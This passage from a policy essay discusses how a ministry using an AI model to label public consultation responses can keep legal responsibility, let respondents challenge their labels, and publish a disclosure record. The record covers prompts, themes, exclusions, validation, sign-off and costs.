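In law, however, the public authority remains responsible for a decision that AI assisted, as Huq points out. Ascher and Lewis quote an American appeals court, which insisted that responsibility for policy stays "with the agency rather than the computer". The judge in the humanities grants case also refused to let the government blame ChatGPT. The ministry therefore cannot defend itself by blaming its supplier, and it needs a contract that requires the supplier to answer its questions. The contract should require notice before the model changes, let the ministry keep the same version for the whole analysis, and settle who stores the inputs and outputs.

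Suppliers will not explain everything about their models. The Center for Progressive Reform notes that SweetREX runs mainly on Google's Gemini, so the federal government is unlikely to fully understand how the model was trained. This matters less for labelling than it might seem, because an agency can test a model on its own consultation responses and measure the errors without knowing the training data. The ministry could use a labelled sample to estimate how often the model misreads second-language writers, which it could not learn from the training data.

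A respondent can most easily contest facts about their own response, such as whether the ministry received it, excluded it as a suspected fake or recorded it as opposing the ban. If the respondent is identifiable, the label on their response will normally be their personal data, so they can ask to see it and to have errors corrected. They can also ask a court to decide whether the ministry considered an important point. They can't demand that the minister agree with them, and they have no practical way to question the model's supplier.

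The Incubator says in Consult's record that the tool has no appeals process because it makes no decisions, and that each department handles complaints about responses in its own way. Consult makes no decisions, but a wrong label can still influence one. A respondent may also have no reason to complain, because departments don't normally tell people how they labelled each response.

### A model disclosure

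The ministry could answer most of these questions in advance by publishing a short record with its report on the consultation. For the lorry ban, it might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Full version name, supplier, settings and dates of the run. We used the same version throughout. |
| Prompts | Annex A contains every prompt, including the description of the proposal and the five alternatives we tried. |
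| Theme list | The model drafted 28 themes. Officials merged nine into others, deleted two and added three, leaving 20. Annex B gives both lists and a reason for each change. |
| Exclusions | We received 26,300 responses. We report 5,900 campaign copies separately and set aside 400 responses that we could not verify. An official read a sample of both groups for new arguments. |
| Validation | Two people separately labelled 1,000 random responses without seeing the model's labels. The report gives the model's error counts beside the corrected figure of 48.0% support. We also planted 20 invented objections, and 19 reached the officials who wrote the overview. |
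| Known gaps | We did not label enough responses from second-language writers to report their views separately. |
| Sign-off | The head of analysis approved the figures, and the lead policy official approved the themes and exclusions. The minister received the overview and the full text of 40 responses. |
| Challenges | Respondents can use their reference number to see their labels and report an error within four weeks. A named team will reply, and we will publish the number of corrections. |

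The sign-off entry should list each approver's post and what that person approved, because nobody can tell from "a human reviewed the results" whom to question. It should also record what the minister received, so that a court or parliamentary committee can check whether it included the solicitor's argument.

The ministry would have to do most of this work anyway. It needs to label 1,000 responses twice to correct its figures, which takes about 33 hours at a minute per label. Writing up the record might take another two or three days. Handling challenges could take longer, at 50 hours if 1% of the 20,000 individual respondents query their labels and each query takes 15 minutes. That is small compared with the 150 staff days that the government estimates it now takes to analyse an average consultation. For a consultation with 200 responses, it is simplest for officials to read them all and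 not use a model.

Disclosure can help people game the tool, though some details are riskier to publish than others. If the ministry publishes the exact rule it uses to detect bots, bot operators can stay just below the threshold next time. It can instead publish the types of evidence it used and the number of responses each one excluded, and let an independent auditor inspect the thresholds. This would have been a reasonable compromise in the vaping consultation, where outsiders had to take the exclusion of 90,835 responses on trust.

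Prompts that choose which responses people will read in full are also worth keeping secret while a consultation is open, since lobbyists could write to match them. But if the ministry reveals a prompt only after the deadline, nobody can be sure that officials didn't change it after seeing the results. The ministry can solve this by publishing the prompt's hash on the opening day and the prompt itself after the deadline. Changing even one comma would produce a different hash, so anyone could check that the published prompt was the original. Secrecy offers little protection for a tool like Consult, because anyone can read the code of its ThemeFinder package.

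A ministry may also worry that publishing its errors will help people who want to sue. It may well help them, particularly if the record shows that the analysis missed a serious objection. But they could get much of the same information through freedom of information requests or a court order, as the grant recipients did with about 3,700 government documents. The ministry would then have to explain why it had not looked for the errors, or why it had found them and not disclosed them.
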